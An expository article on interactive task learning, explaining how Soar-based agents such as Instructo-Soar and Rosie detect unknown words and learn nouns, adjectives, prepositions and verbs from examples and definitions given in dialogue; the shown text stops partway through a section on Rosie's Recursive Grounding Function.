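# How instructable agents notice unknown words and learn them through dialogue

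## What it means for an instruction to use a term the agent lacks

Interactive task learning is an approach in artificial intelligence in which a person teaches a machine a new task while the machine tries to perform it. The person explains the task in ordinary language, demonstrates it, or does both. The learner, called an agent whether it is a robot or a program, can ask questions along the way and has to use the answers almost immediately. In most other machine learning, as Laird, Mohan and colleagues point out in *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning* (2019), a designer typically picks one kind of knowledge and one algorithm to suit it, and the learner has little control over its training. An agent that learns a whole task in conversation has to learn goals, permitted actions, failure conditions and word meanings together, usually from a few examples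 of each.

*Teaching Robots New Tasks through Natural Interaction* (Chai, Cakmak and Sidner, 2019) describes a hypothetical household robot, Mia, whose owner tells it to "grind the onion". Mia recognises onions but does not know what "grind" means, so it asks for instructions. The owner tells it to cut the onion in half, put the pieces in the blender and press the top button. Mia observes what happens to the onion, and afterwards it can also grind a carrot if it knows what a carrot is.

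The explanation works because Mia can already connect "blender" and "press" to something it sees or does. Researchers call this connection between a word and the objects, relations or actions it stands for grounding. *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (2024), following a 1990 paper by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, contrasts grounding with defining words using other words. A verbal definition can still help a robot, as long as the chain of definitions ends in words connected to the robot's sensors or motors.

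### From Instructo-Soar to Rosie

Researchers have long built such agents on Soar, a cognitive architecture from the early 1980s. A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories, decision procedures and learning mechanisms on which people build agents. Huffman and Laird's *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (1995) describes Instructo-Soar, an agent for a robotic domain that accepted unknown commands at any point in a lesson. Earlier "learning apprentice" systems mostly could not take unknown commands at all. When the teacher told Instructo-Soar to push a green button, it replied that this was new and asked how. One of the steps the teacher then gave, moving above the button, was also new, so it asked about that too. This gives teachers a lot of freedom. By Huffman's count, they can teach a procedure of six basic actions with over 100 different sequences of instructions, and one of seven with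 over 400. Huffman and Laird mostly left language understanding aside and used standard techniques for it. Rosie (Robotic Soar Instructable Entity), which Laird's group at the University of Michigan developed from 2012 on, learns nouns, adjectives, prepositions and verbs from its teacher. It also learns dozens of simple games and puzzles, and errands such as fetching an object.

### What the designers build in

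Every agent of this kind starts with some primitives, which are features, relations, functions or actions that designers built in and that dialogue does not have to teach. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2012) describes Rosie's early primitives in some detail. The robot was an arm at a table of coloured foam blocks, with a camera overhead and four named places (stove, dishwasher, garbage and pantry). For single objects, it had feature spaces for colour, size and shape, with no regions marked out in any of them. For a pair of objects, it could check, on each of three axes, whether one was aligned with the other or lay to one side of it, and how far apart they were. The arm took three commands: point to, pick up and put down.

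Rosie built its new meanings out of these pieces. "Red" became a region of the colour space, "left of" a combination of positions along the axes, and "move" a pick-up followed by a put-down. The agent's concept repertoire, meaning everything it can recognise or carry out at a given time, could therefore grow considerably and still never include "rough" or "warm", because nothing in the system measured texture or temperature. Mohan and colleagues concede that a teacher cannot teach this agent an adjective that none of the three feature spaces captures. Huffman and Laird had earlier drawn the same line, requiring an agent to comprehend whatever it can represent but not to interpret the rest.

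### Memories, operators and impasses

Two of Soar's memories matter for vocabulary. Working memory holds the present situation, including the objects in view, the current goal, the latest sentence and the results of reasoning so far. Semantic memory holds long-term facts, which in Rosie include the links between words and their meanings. For example, "red" is linked to an internal symbol such as R43, which corresponds to a region of the colour space. To retrieve a fact, the agent places a partial description of it, called a cue, in a buffer, and the best match is returned. According to Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, a fact is more likely to be retrieved if it has been used recently and frequently, or if it is linked to other items in working memory. The agent has to store each new meaning deliberately during a lesson, because nothing enters semantic memory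 automatically.

Soar makes decisions by selecting operators. An operator is an action, either external (turning, speaking) or internal (adding two numbers, looking up a word). If-then rules propose operators that suit the situation, and other rules rank the proposals. Soar can select only one operator at a time, and further rules then apply it.

When the rules do not settle what to do next, Soar reaches an impasse. The Soar manual lists three types. Either no rule proposes a new operator, or several operators are proposed and nothing ranks them well enough, or the agent has selected an operator but does not know how to apply it. Soar responds by creating a substate, a separate workspace in which the agent uses the same machinery to try to resolve the impasse. There it can plan, search its memories, or look for help outside. Instructable agents rely on the last option and ask a person for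 the missing knowledge. Rosie, for example, reaches an impasse when it fails to retrieve the meaning of a word, and it then asks a question.

An impasse does not always mean that the agent lacks a concept. Laird notes that the "selected but cannot apply" type also arises when an action takes time in the world, in which case the agent should wait. It arises too whenever the agent breaks a large action, such as fetching, into smaller ones it already knows. Conversely, some missing knowledge never causes an impasse. Huffman and Laird give the example of an agent that does a job correctly but inefficiently. The main alternative in their day was to have the teacher verify every step of the agent's reasoning, as systems called LEAP and DISCIPLE did. This lets the teacher see steps that cause no impasse, but it requires the teacher to check them all.

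Chunking turns the work done in a substate into a reusable rule. When the substate produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it, finds the features of the original situation that those rules depended on, and writes a new rule with those features as conditions and the result as its action. When a similar situation comes up again, the new rule fires and no impasse occurs.

The rule should leave out details that don't affect whether the action works. Huffman and Laird imagine someone telling an agent to block open an office door and to pick up a red block to do it. The object needn't be red, or even a block, as long as it weighs enough (more than five pounds, say) to hold the door. An agent that can work out why the block holds the door learns a rule about weight, whereas one that memorises the lesson looks for red blocks. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*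 (2026), a review that compares the older architectures with current agents, still treats this kind of learning as Soar's signature: an unresolved choice opens a child problem, the result returns to the parent, and a new rule records the resolution.

### Kinds of gap

A gap is a concept that an instruction requires and the agent lacks, whether or not the agent notices. Some basic logic helps distinguish the kinds of gap. *SECURE* (Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues, 2024; proceedings version 2026) represents a scene with a model in three parts: a set of objects, a vocabulary of predicates such as "apple", and an interpretation that assigns to each predicate the objects it is true of.

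The simplest case is a word that isn't in the agent's vocabulary. Many systems have had no good response even to this. Tucker, Aksaray and colleagues, in *Learning Unknown Groundings for Natural Language Interaction with Mobile Robots*, observe that the models of their time assumed a fixed list of phrases and object types, and that inference failed when a command went outside the list. The agent may still have the concept that the unknown word refers to. If it has the concept of garbage but lacks the word "trash", for example, it only needs to learn that "trash" is a synonym for "garbage".

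A known word used in a sense the agent lacks is harder to detect than an unknown word, because the lookup succeeds. Laird's example is "bank". An agent that has recently used the financial meaning will tend to retrieve it again, while an agent in a canoe will more likely retrieve the side of the river. This works well if the agent has both meanings, but if it has only the financial one, the lookup still finds a match and doesn't itself cause an impasse.

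Sometimes the agent knows the word, but the object is missing from the scene. The interpretation of "mug" is then empty, which Rubavicius and colleagues call reference failure. This seldom happens to a robot arm at a small table. Mininger and Laird (2016), in *Interactively Learning Strategies for Handling References to Unseen or Unknown Objects*, encountered it when they moved their agent, Rosie, to a mobile robot in a large environment with many rooms, where the teacher could mention things the robot had not seen. The agent can search for the object or ask where it is. Rosie can learn, for instance, where people keep a certain type of object and go there to look for one. The agent lacks an object here rather than a concept, but the case still belongs on the list because the agent cannot always tell which of the two it lacks. The mug may be in another room, or it may be on the table in a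 shape that the agent's mug classifier was not trained on.

An unmapped relation is one that the instruction names but the agent cannot yet express through its primitives. Before anyone taught Rosie "left of", it could measure positions along three axes but had not connected any combination of them to the phrase. It can learn that connection from a few demonstrations. An agent whose only primitives are alignments and distances cannot learn "belongs to" this way, because no combination of them amounts to ownership. A programmer has to add a new primitive.

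Verbs pose a further problem because a verb can stand for a goal, a procedure or both. Chai and colleagues note that a list of the items in a living room and where each belongs is a complete goal for "tidy up the living room", though it contains no steps. In Laird and colleagues' example of a four-layer key lime cake, few people could define the finished cake precisely enough to work out how to make it, yet most can follow the recipe. An agent that has the goal can try to plan how to reach it, while an agent that has only the procedure can repeat the steps but has no independent way to check whether they worked.

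Huffman and Laird distinguish three possibilities for any command. The agent may know the action and perform it, it may know the action but not how to perform it in the present situation because extra steps are needed, or it may not know the action at all. The second case is easy to overlook. An agent that knows "pick up" but is standing at the wrong table may not know that it must first move to the right one, and defining "pick up" again will not teach it that step. Human teachers often give learners commands they cannot yet carry out. Huffman and Laird cite the psychologist James Wertsch, who found that adults give children directives the children do not understand and then guide them through what to do.

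An unaware agent lacks the concept as well as the word. Its set of hypotheses does not contain the concept at all, which is different from being unsure among concepts it has. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a barley farm. After several harvests, an agent believes it knows which seed and fertiliser suit the climate. Then one year much of the crop comes out deformed. A neighbouring farmer explains that a fungus spreads in high temperatures, and that fungicide would protect future crops. Until then, the agent had no variable for fungus and no action for applying fungicide. Planting more barley would probably not have revealed either, so Innes and colleagues give their agent an expert to talk to.

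An agent that lacks a term differs from one that is merely uncertain, because it can't represent the possibilities the term distinguishes. Take a scene with *n* objects and an agent with *k* one-place predicates, such as "red" and "apple". Each predicate is true or false of each object, so the agent can describe the scene in 2^(*nk*) ways. With five objects and ten predicates, that makes 2^50 descriptions. An uncertain agent assigns probabilities to these descriptions and updates them as evidence comes in. Adding "granny smith" as an eleventh predicate multiplies the number of descriptions by 2^5, or 32. Until then, the agent can't work out which apples are granny smiths by updating its probabilities, because none of its descriptions includes that predicate. In SECURE, an agent that was wholly unaware of a concept starts by giving it a probability of 0.5 for each object, to represent complete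 ignorance.

An unknown word is often the first sign of unawareness, but either can occur without the other. An agent that knows the word "garbage" may not know "trash", even though it already has the concept. The barley farmer was unaware of fungus before the neighbour came by, but had heard no unknown word, so no failed lookup could reveal the gap. Broad training of the perception system does not remove the problem either. Rubavicius and colleagues tried Grounding DINO, a neural network that finds objects matching a phrase. It locates fruit very well in general but did not work out of the box when they asked it for a "granny smith", presumably because its training data had no examples with that label.

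### When the agent knows the words and not which thing is meant

An ambiguous instruction has several readings, but the agent has every concept that each reading involves, so it isn't missing a term. If Rosie sees two blocks and gets an instruction about "the block", it can ask which one, and the teacher can answer that it is the one in the pantry. An underspecified instruction leaves out something the agent needs in order to act. For example, the robot dialogues in *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* contain the command "continue". A robot may know this word, but it can obey the command only if it works out which movement the speaker has in mind and the parameters of that movement.

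One way to tell an ambiguity from a gap is to check whether the agent could have listed the possible answers before asking. An agent that asks "which block?" could have, since the answers are the blocks in front of it, and the reply picks one without adding a new concept. An agent that asks what a granny smith is could not have listed the answers. The same check works for words with several senses. An agent with both meanings of "bank" in memory faces an ambiguity, while an agent with only one of them has a gap.

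An agent's own signals do not always distinguish a missing meaning from an ambiguous reference. In Rosie, a missing meaning and an ambiguity that context cannot resolve both lead to an impasse. Similarly, in SECURE's logic, "the two granny smiths" implies that there are exactly two, so a scene with three gives the same empty result as a scene with none. If the agent registers only that the reference failed, it must examine why before it can choose between asking "which two?" and "what is a granny smith?".

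### "Stow the tall mug abaft the kettle"

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose a teacher in the galley of a small boat tells the agent, "Stow the tall mug abaft the kettle." The agent has grounded "tall", "mug" and "kettle", and it can see one kettle but no mug. It has no entry for "stow" or for "abaft", a sailor's word for "nearer the stern than".

| Word | What the agent has | Gap | Question that would close it |
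|---|---|---|---|
| stow | No stored meaning | Unknown word; verb with unknown goal and procedure | "What should be true once I have stowed something?" and, if planning fails, "What do I do first?" |
| tall | A grounded adjective | None | None |
| mug | A grounded noun, nothing in view that fits | Known word with no referent in view | "Where is the mug?" |
| abaft | No stored meaning | Unknown word; unmapped relation | "What does 'abaft' mean?" or "Can you show me something abaft the kettle?" |
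| kettle | A grounded noun, one kettle in view | None | None |

The two occurrences of "the" cause no problem yet. If the agent opens a locker and finds two tall mugs, the instruction is ambiguous and the agent should ask which mug is meant. It could not have known to ask this earlier, so an agent cannot always find every problem in one pass through the sentence. Rosie handles multiple failures one at a time, each in its own exchange with the teacher.

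The teacher's answer may itself contain terms the agent lacks. If the teacher says that "stow" means "put away", the agent can use that definition only if it has grounded "put away". If the teacher says that "abaft" means "towards the stern", the agent has to know where the stern is. An agent with Rosie's spatial primitives could learn from examples that the mug should lie farther along one axis than the kettle. That would work as long as the camera kept its position relative to the boat, since Mohan and colleagues had their agent learn each preposition from a single perspective, the teacher's.

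Two changes to the example illustrate the gaps missing from the table. Suppose first that this crew calls the big soup pot "the kettle". The agent retrieves its own meaning of the word, finds a tea kettle on the counter, and will put the mug behind the wrong object. The agent knows "kettle" in another sense, so it has no obvious reason to ask the question that would help ("Do you mean this one?").

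Suppose next that the teacher avoids the nautical words and says, "Put the tall mug behind the kettle." The agent knows all of these words and can see the mug. It puts the mug behind the kettle, and the mug slides off when the boat heels over. Part of what a sailor means by stowing is securing a thing so that it cannot move, but this agent has no variable for whether an object is secure and is unaware of the possibility. Because it knows every word in the instruction, it has no occasion to ask. If the teacher had said "stow," the agent could at least have asked what the word meant, and the teacher might then have mentioned sliding.

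How much an agent can gain from talking to its teacher therefore depends on how often it notices a gap, including gaps that come with no unfamiliar word, and how much it learns from the answer when it asks.

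## Learning unknown words from examples in Rosie

Rosie notices an unknown word when it looks the word up in semantic memory and finds nothing. Mohan and colleagues built the agent this way in 2012, and later versions kept the method. When a lookup fails, Rosie sets the teacher's command aside, asks a question, stores what it learns from the answer, and returns to the command.

### From a command to a question

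The teacher types into a chat window and can point at an object by clicking on it in the camera feed. A parser with a fixed dictionary and grammar works out the structure of the sentence. Rosie then classifies the sentence as, for example, a command, a description or a statement of a goal, and uses the class and the conversation so far to decide what to do. The parser also identifies the roles of unknown words. For example, it identifies "orange" as a description of the triangle and "store" as the verb, so Rosie can ask for the right kind of lesson for each.

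Next, Rosie tries to connect the words to the table in front of it, a step that Mohan, Mininger and Laird (2016) describe in *Towards an Indexical Model of Situated Language Comprehension for Cognitive Agents*. For "the red cylinder", Rosie looks for an entry under "red". The entry leads to a symbol, C22 in their example, for one class in the colour classifier. Rosie does the same for "cylinder" and then searches working memory for an object that carries both symbols. Prepositions lead to stored spatial relations and verbs to stored tasks. Rosie then discards any reading it can't carry out. In "Open it", for instance, "it" can only refer to the stove or the pantry, because nothing else on the table opens.

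*Cognitive Robotics Using the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, Kinkade and colleagues, 2012) lists the steps that follow a failed lookup. The agent searches its memories for earlier instructions that fit the situation, and asks the teacher only if it finds none. It then has to connect the answer to the objects and actions around it, and if it can't, it asks for more instruction. After acting on the answer, it can review what happened and generalise from it.

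Rosie's lookup test is crude, but it works well on new words. It catches any word that the parser can handle but that has no entry, and Laird and colleagues report that Rosie starts a new interaction whenever it encounters a new word. However, the test only checks that an entry exists, so it doesn't flag a word that Rosie has learned from one poor example.

Rosie can also ask for examples of words it already knows. According to Mohan, Mininger and Laird, if no object matches "the red cylinder", Rosie takes this as a sign that it lacks the knowledge to interpret the phrase and asks for training examples. It would do so even if it knew the words and the cylinder were merely out of view.

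### A stack of unfinished questions

One command can contain several unknown words, and the answer to a question can introduce another. Rosie keeps track of the dialogue using a model that Mohan and colleagues adapted from Rich and Sidner (1998). The model divides a dialogue into segments, each with one purpose, such as learning the goal of a verb. A segment consists of events, which can be utterances, actions on the table or successful learning. Rosie keeps the open segments in a stack and works on the top one. When a segment has achieved its purpose, Rosie removes it and returns to the one underneath. Either party can open a segment, and a new segment needn't serve the current purpose, so the teacher can interrupt a lesson with something unrelated.

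The published lesson begins with the command "Store the orange triangle". Rosie doesn't know "store" or "orange", or the word "in", which comes up later.

Rosie has to find out which property "orange" describes. It can ask a question like "what type of attribute is red?", an example from *Agent Requirements for Effective and Efficient Task-Oriented Dialog* (Mohan, Kirk and colleagues, 2015). The teacher can reply "a color". The open segment records why Rosie asked, so Rosie can read this fragment as the full statement that red is a colour. In the lesson on "orange", the teacher also indicates an object and says "This is orange", and Rosie uses the object as a training example.

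For "store", Rosie opens a segment to learn the verb, then another on top of it to learn the verb's goal. The teacher's description of the goal contains the unknown preposition "in", so Rosie adds a third segment to the top of the stack to learn that. While learning the preposition, Rosie treats a sentence like "The orange object is in the garbage" as an example of the relation. The teacher can use "orange" in that sentence even though Rosie learned it only moments earlier.

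Once Rosie has learned "in", it can understand the goal and store it. The verb's segment stays open because Rosie still doesn't know how to reach the goal. So it asks for the actions and carries out each one as the teacher gives it, until the triangle is in the pantry.

Rosie also has to keep track of what each answer is for. In Mohan, Kirk and Laird (2016), *A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction*, the agent leaves a summary of each failure on the stack, with links to its incomplete entry for the verb, and attaches the teacher's answer to that entry. Mohan, Kirk and Laird also taught the same tasks to copies of the agent with different starting knowledge. A copy that started with only its primitive actions opened extra dialogues about objects and spatial relations, while copies that already had this knowledge skipped them. The teacher therefore doesn't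 have to remember what the agent has learned or teach words in a particular order.

### Adjectives and nouns

Rosie links each adjective or noun to an internal symbol, which it links to a region of a feature space. Mohan and colleagues used the symbol instead of a direct link so that a later version could give two words the same meaning, or give one word several meanings, such as "orange" for both a colour and a shape.

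If a teacher shows Rosie a small orange triangle and calls it "orange", the example alone isn't enough to tell whether the word refers to size, colour or shape. A learner without help would need more objects to rule out the wrong answers. Rosie asks which property the word refers to, then uses the object to train only the classifier for that property. It has no expectations about the answer, so if the teacher says that "red" is a shape, Rosie will learn it as a shape.

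Rosie has a *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier for each property. Each classifier stores its training examples and labels a new object according to the most similar ones, with closer examples counting for more. For colour, similarity depends on the average red, green and blue values of the points the camera records on the object. Mohan and colleagues chose this method because it can add an example at any time and handle many classes at once. It also allows one word to cover separate regions of a feature space. They note that their approach would work with other classifiers too.

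Since Rosie learns the properties separately, it can combine them. Four colours, two sizes and four shapes make 32 possible descriptions, and Rosie can learn all of them from ten words. It can pick out a large orange triangle without having seen one if it has learned "large", "orange" and "triangle" from other objects.

With this design, Rosie is better at noticing unknown words than unfamiliar perceptual categories. A nearest-neighbour classifier assigns every object to one of its known classes unless a designer adds a cut-off for objects that are too different from all the examples. Without a cut-off, it might classify a purple block as blue. Rosie can detect that it hasn't learned "purple" when the teacher says the word and the lookup fails, but it may not detect this just from seeing the block.

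### Prepositions

To teach a preposition, the teacher names two objects and the relation between them, as in "The square is left of the circle." Rosie then uses its built-in tests to check the objects' alignment and the distance between them. On each axis where they aren't aligned, Rosie records whether the square's position is "less than" or "greater than" the circle's. It measures distance between the objects' closest surfaces.

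After one example, Rosie assumes that every direction it measured is part of the word's meaning, and further examples relax this assumption. Mohan and colleagues illustrate the process with three squares placed to the left of a circle. X runs from left to right, Y runs across the table in the other direction, and Z is height.

| Examples so far | Allowed on X | Allowed on Y | Allowed on Z |
|---|---|---|---|
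| One | less than | aligned | aligned |
| Two | less than | aligned or less than | aligned |
| Three | less than | aligned, less than or greater than | aligned |

At first, "left of" means directly to the left. After the third example, Rosie allows any position on Y, so the full meaning becomes "less than on X, and aligned on Z, and anything on Y". The condition on Z, the height, remains because all three squares were on the same surface as the circle. A person would probably still call an object on a shelf "left of" the circle, but Rosie has seen no such example.

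Rosie combines alternatives on the same axis with "or" and combines the axes with "and". Each axis has three possible values, so it has seven non-empty sets of allowed values, and the three axes together give 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 possible directional meanings. Some relations don't fit this pattern. For example, a teacher might want a word for objects that are either behind and to the left or in front and to the right. After an example of each, Rosie would allow both left and right on one axis and both behind and in front on the other. It would then also accept an object behind and to the right, which the teacher didn't intend.

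Distances help Rosie learn words such as "near". One example can't show whether distance matters, but several give Rosie a range of distances. A narrow range suggests that the word depends on distance, while a wide one, as with "left of", suggests that it doesn't. Rosie also records whether the objects in any example were aligned on all three axes at once, which lets it recognise when one object is inside or intersects another, as with "in".

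To obey a command, Rosie has to turn the relation back into a position. When several values are allowed on an axis, it picks one at random. If it picks "aligned", it uses a distance of zero, and otherwise it uses the average distance in the examples. If Rosie is told to put something to the left of the pantry, it might choose a point 1.7 units to the left on X, with Y and Z unchanged.

### Verbs

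A new verb leads to several failures in turn. When Rosie first looks up "store" with a direct object, it finds nothing. Mohan, Kirk and Laird describe how it immediately creates an entry that links the word and an open slot for the object to a new operator. When Rosie tries to use this operator, it finds that the operator has no goal and asks for one. Once it has the goal, it finds that it has no rules for reaching it and asks what to do.

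In *Learning Goal-Oriented Hierarchical Tasks from Situated Interactive Instruction* (2014), Mohan and Laird extended these lessons to longer tasks. For example, the goal of "Store the red cylinder" is for the cylinder to be in the pantry and the pantry to be closed. The teacher states this goal, tells Rosie to open the pantry, move the cylinder into it and close it, and then says that the task is done.

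Rosie tries to work out why these three steps succeeded rather than just memorising them. As in Huffman and Laird's example of the door and the red block, knowing the reason lets the agent drop details that don't matter. Researchers call this explanation-based learning. Rosie uses Soar's episodic memory, which automatically records snapshots of working memory, to recall the situation in which it first asked for help. It then simulates the teacher's actions from there, using built-in models of what its primitive actions do. If the simulation reaches the goal, chunking turns the explanation into rules.

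Rosie learns several rules for "store", one of which is to close the pantry if it is open and the object is inside. The rule leaves out the object's colour, its exact position and what else is on the table, because none of these affected the outcome. Rosie can also start in the middle of a task, so it skips the opening step if the pantry is already open.

Explanation also removes unnecessary steps. Mohan, Kirk and Laird give the example of a teacher who wants a blue cylinder in the garbage but has Rosie put it in the pantry first, then pick it up again. The pantry step didn't contribute to the goal, so Rosie learns only to pick up the object and put it in its destination. Instructo-Soar, Rosie's 1995 predecessor, couldn't replay an entire lesson in this way. According to Mohan and Laird, it needed *n* guided executions to learn a task with *n* actions.

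Rosie also has to decide which objects it can replace, and it does this from the wording of the command. The cylinder appears in "Store the red cylinder", so Rosie treats it as a variable and can later store a triangle. The pantry appears only in the goal and the steps, so Rosie treats it as a fixed part of "store". If it made everything a variable, it would lose the fact that storing involves the pantry. But the rule fails when the right place depends on the object. Mohan and Laird concede that their agent can't learn a useful version of "store" if eggs and rice belong in different places.

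The researchers tested how these variables affected learning in a simulator with four objects and four locations, where the agent could start from 16 different states. With variables, the number of interactions needed for "cook" fell sharply after a few attempts. Without them, Rosie still generalised across starting states but took longer to cover all the commands. For "place", which had 128 possible commands, the version with variables needed only the command itself after six attempts.

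Rosie can use tasks it has learned as steps in new ones. Mohan and Laird taught Rosie seven tasks in sequence and compared the results with those from erasing its knowledge after each task. An agent that already knew "place" needed fewer interactions to learn "store" or "cook", because both involve putting an object somewhere. "Stack" involves doing this more than once, so Rosie saved some interactions even within that task.

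Once Rosie knows the goal, it can also search through its available actions before asking the teacher for the next step. Without search, it relies on the teacher for every step of "store". When Mohan and Laird let it look four actions ahead, it found the whole solution and didn't ask for any actions. However, processing time grows exponentially with the depth of the search, as Mohan and colleagues noted in 2015.

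All of this works only if the teacher can state a goal as a set of conditions that must all hold at once. The 2014 agent couldn't learn to keep a kitchen clean or to patrol, because neither task ends in a goal state. Later work on Rosie relaxed some of these limits. In *Expanding Task Diversity in Explanation-Based Interactive Task Learning*, the agent can also learn a task as a procedure, and can add conditions, time constraints and loops to subtasks.

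### How few examples Rosie needed

Soar Technology, a company in Ann Arbor, carried out the 2012 evaluation. For each type of word, the evaluators created a set of examples and presented them in random order. They tested Rosie on each example before giving any instruction on it. If Rosie didn't know the answer or got it wrong, they gave Rosie the relevant instruction and added the example to its training set. They planned to repeat the examples until Rosie got them all right twice in a row, and they averaged the results over three runs.

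| What Rosie learned | Test material | Average examples needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 12 objects drawn from a set with four colours | 1 per colour | 100% correct |
| Sizes | 12 objects drawn from a set with two sizes | 1.5 per size | 100% correct |
| Shapes | 12 objects drawn from a set with four shapes | 12.9 per shape | 96% correct |
| Prepositions | 144 cases covering six prepositions | 3.17 per preposition | 93.98% correct |
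| Verbs | Five command templates using "move", "store" and "discard" | 1.26 per action command | All test commands carried out correctly |

Rosie achieved its impressive colour result on an easy task. The four foam colours have very different red, green and blue values, so one example of each is enough to separate them. Shape was harder to judge from the features Rosie's camera provided. Learning four shapes took 12.9 examples each, or about 52 in total. The set had only 12 objects, so Rosie must have needed correction on some of them several times. The 96% result is therefore weak evidence of how well Rosie would recognise a triangle it had never seen. It is also hard to reconcile with the plan to continue until Rosie had made no mistakes in two successive rounds.

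For prepositions, the evaluators placed a red and a blue object on the table and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the blue one was to the right of the red one. Guessing alone would get some of these right. Harder words took more examples. "Near" took 4.67 on average, because Rosie had to learn a range of distances. "Behind" took only one, because the evaluators used it to mean directly behind, so Rosie's strict first guess was already correct.

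The verb test is the best evidence that Rosie can generalise. The evaluators varied the objects, the locations and whether the arm was already holding something, and they deliberately included unnecessary actions in the lessons. They tested Rosie on five new random versions of each template, and it carried out all 25 correctly. After two examples, Rosie could perform all 64 possible versions of one template, moving an object to the right of another object or a location. However, Rosie already had most of the relevant knowledge, because its designers had given it the primitive actions and accurate models of their effects.

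In another test, Rosie began with no word meanings and received a series of commands built from nine nouns and adjectives, three prepositions and three verbs. Rosie started 24 interactions while learning to carry out the first command. The number fell with later commands, until Rosie asked nothing and the teacher's command was the only interaction. Rosie also responded quickly enough for conversation, taking less than 1.1 seconds when it didn't have to move the arm or learn by simulating a task.

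This shows that Rosie remembers what it learns and uses it in new combinations. But the commands used only 15 words, so Rosie was bound to run out of unknown words if it remembered their meanings. It would keep asking questions if a teacher kept introducing new words. The test also doesn't measure how reliably Rosie notices other kinds of gaps in its knowledge. In the tests of individual words, the evaluators responded the same way whether Rosie said it didn't know or confidently gave a wrong answer, and the published averages combine the two cases.

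The setting also made the task much easier. Every object was a single-coloured foam block whose shape the overhead camera could recognise from its outline. All the nouns and adjectives in the tests described colour, size or shape, the three properties for which Rosie had feature spaces. Three runs give only a rough estimate of how much the results depend on the order of the lessons. Rosie also relied on a small, hand-built grammar and couldn't learn new kinds of sentences, only new words within the kinds it already understood.

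Mohan and colleagues also assumed a teacher who makes no mistakes, and they acknowledged that their methods are vulnerable to errors. One wrong example of a preposition can do a lot of damage because new examples only add possibilities. Suppose a teacher has given the three examples of "left of", then confuses left and right and presents a square to the right of the circle as a fourth. Rosie would then allow both "less than" and "greater than" on X, and accept almost any object on the table as left of the circle. Further correct examples wouldn't remove the mistake. In 2019, Laird and colleagues reported that Rosie still treated every instruction as correct, and that they were working on ways to revise what it had learned.

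## Defining a new term through terms the agent already knows

In 2012, Rosie learned "orange" from an orange object that the teacher indicated. This method works badly for a word like "captured" in a board game. The teacher would need a series of boards to show that the colour of the piece on a square matters, while its shape and the position of the square don't. The teacher can instead define the word in one sentence, by saying that a location is captured if it is below a red block.

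*Recursive Spoken Instruction-Based One-Shot Object and Action Learning* (Scheutz, Krause and colleagues, 2018) divides a definition into the new term (the definiendum) and the words that give its meaning (the definiens). For example, it defines a medical kit as a white box with a red cross on it and a handle on top. A robot that can already detect white things, boxes, crosses and handles, and can tell when one thing is on another, can recognise a medical kit without having seen one. The paper treats actions the same way, so "follow" can mean staying within one metre of the speaker.

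### Definitions and examples compared

To define a new term, the teacher has to put the concept into words the agent can ground, whereas teaching by example only requires an instance to show. But definitions can convey things that are hard to show. Kirk (2019), in *Learning Hierarchical Compositional Task Definitions through Online Situated Interactive Language Instruction*, lists many such definitions from Rosie's lessons in games and puzzles. An object is "clear" if it is not below a block, which is a fact about something absent. A free square in Tic-Tac-Toe is a "fork" if more than one captured square is near it, which requires counting. A steak is "well-done" if it is brown and hotter than 150 degrees, which requires a threshold.

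| | Examples | Definitions |
|---|---|---|
| What the teacher supplies | Instances of the concept | A sentence, and further sentences for any word in it that the agent can't ground |
| What they suit | Colours, shapes and other things people recognise more easily than they describe | Rules, counts, comparisons, negations and roles in a task |
| How they go wrong | The agent attends to the wrong feature or keeps an accidental one | The sentence contains an ungrounded word or leaves out a condition |
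| What they add | New regions in the agent's feature spaces | New combinations of concepts the agent has |

Definitions depend on concepts the agent has acquired some other way. The version of Rosie that learns games starts with the colours, shapes, sizes and spatial relations that earlier versions learned from examples. Scheutz and colleagues note that what a robot learns from a definition is only as robust as the detectors it uses. If the four detectors for a medical kit (white, box, cross and handle) were each right 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, all four would be right only about 81% of the time. Kirk avoids this problem by assuming that Rosie perceives the game board completely and without noise.

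Rosie also needs an example when it learns by definition. Before the teacher describes a goal or an action, Rosie asks to see a state in which the goal holds or the action is legal. It can then immediately check the description against that state, which catches definitions that are too narrow. For instance, one of Kirk's sentences defines blocks as "in a line" if they are in the same row. If the teacher gave this definition while showing three blocks in a column, Rosie would find no line and detect that something was wrong.

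The check doesn't catch definitions that are too broad, because these fit the example too. Kirk illustrates this with "if a banana is yellow then it is ripe". Rosie leaves out any condition that appears in both halves of the sentence, so it drops "banana" and learns that "ripe" means yellow. It also treats "if" as "if and only if", so it would count all yellow objects, and only those, as ripe. Kirk chose to leave out shared conditions so that definitions could be reused. For example, a teacher who defines "clear" for locations doesn't have to define it again for blocks. This rule caused few problems in the games, and Kirk says it would be easy to reverse, though that would require more teaching.

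Some definitions are correct only within one task. In a river-crossing puzzle about jealous husbands, the teacher defines a woman's husband as the man with the same last name. This works because each couple in the puzzle has a different last name, but outside the puzzle the definition could also match her brother.

### The Recursive Grounding Function

A single instruction can contain several undefined words. *A Demonstration of Interactive Task Learning* (Kirk, Mininger and Laird, 2016) presents a version of Rosie that can learn a move in Othello. The teacher tells Rosie that it can place a piece on a clear location if the locations between that one and a captured location are occupied. Rosie then asks for definitions of "clear", "captured" and "occupied". The teacher might reply that a location is occupied if it is below an enemy piece. Rosie can also learn a goal from a finished state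 that the teacher shows it. It describes its guess about the goal, and the teacher corrects the guess.

At first, Rosie asked about whichever undefined term came first in the sentence. This became inadequate as descriptions grew more complex, because one unknown term can depend on another. *Learning Hierarchical Symbolic Representations to Support Interactive Task Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (Kirk and Laird, 2019) introduced the Recursive Grounding Function, a procedure for choosing what to ask.

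The procedure works on a list of predicates, which are tests that are true or false of objects. For example, the teacher might describe the goal of a block puzzle as a small block on a medium block, with a large block below the medium one. Rosie turns this into the following formula, in which ∧ means "and":

goal(x₁, x₂, x₃) = small(x₁) ∧ medium(x₂) ∧ large(x₃) ∧ on(x₁, x₂) ∧ below(x₃, x₂)

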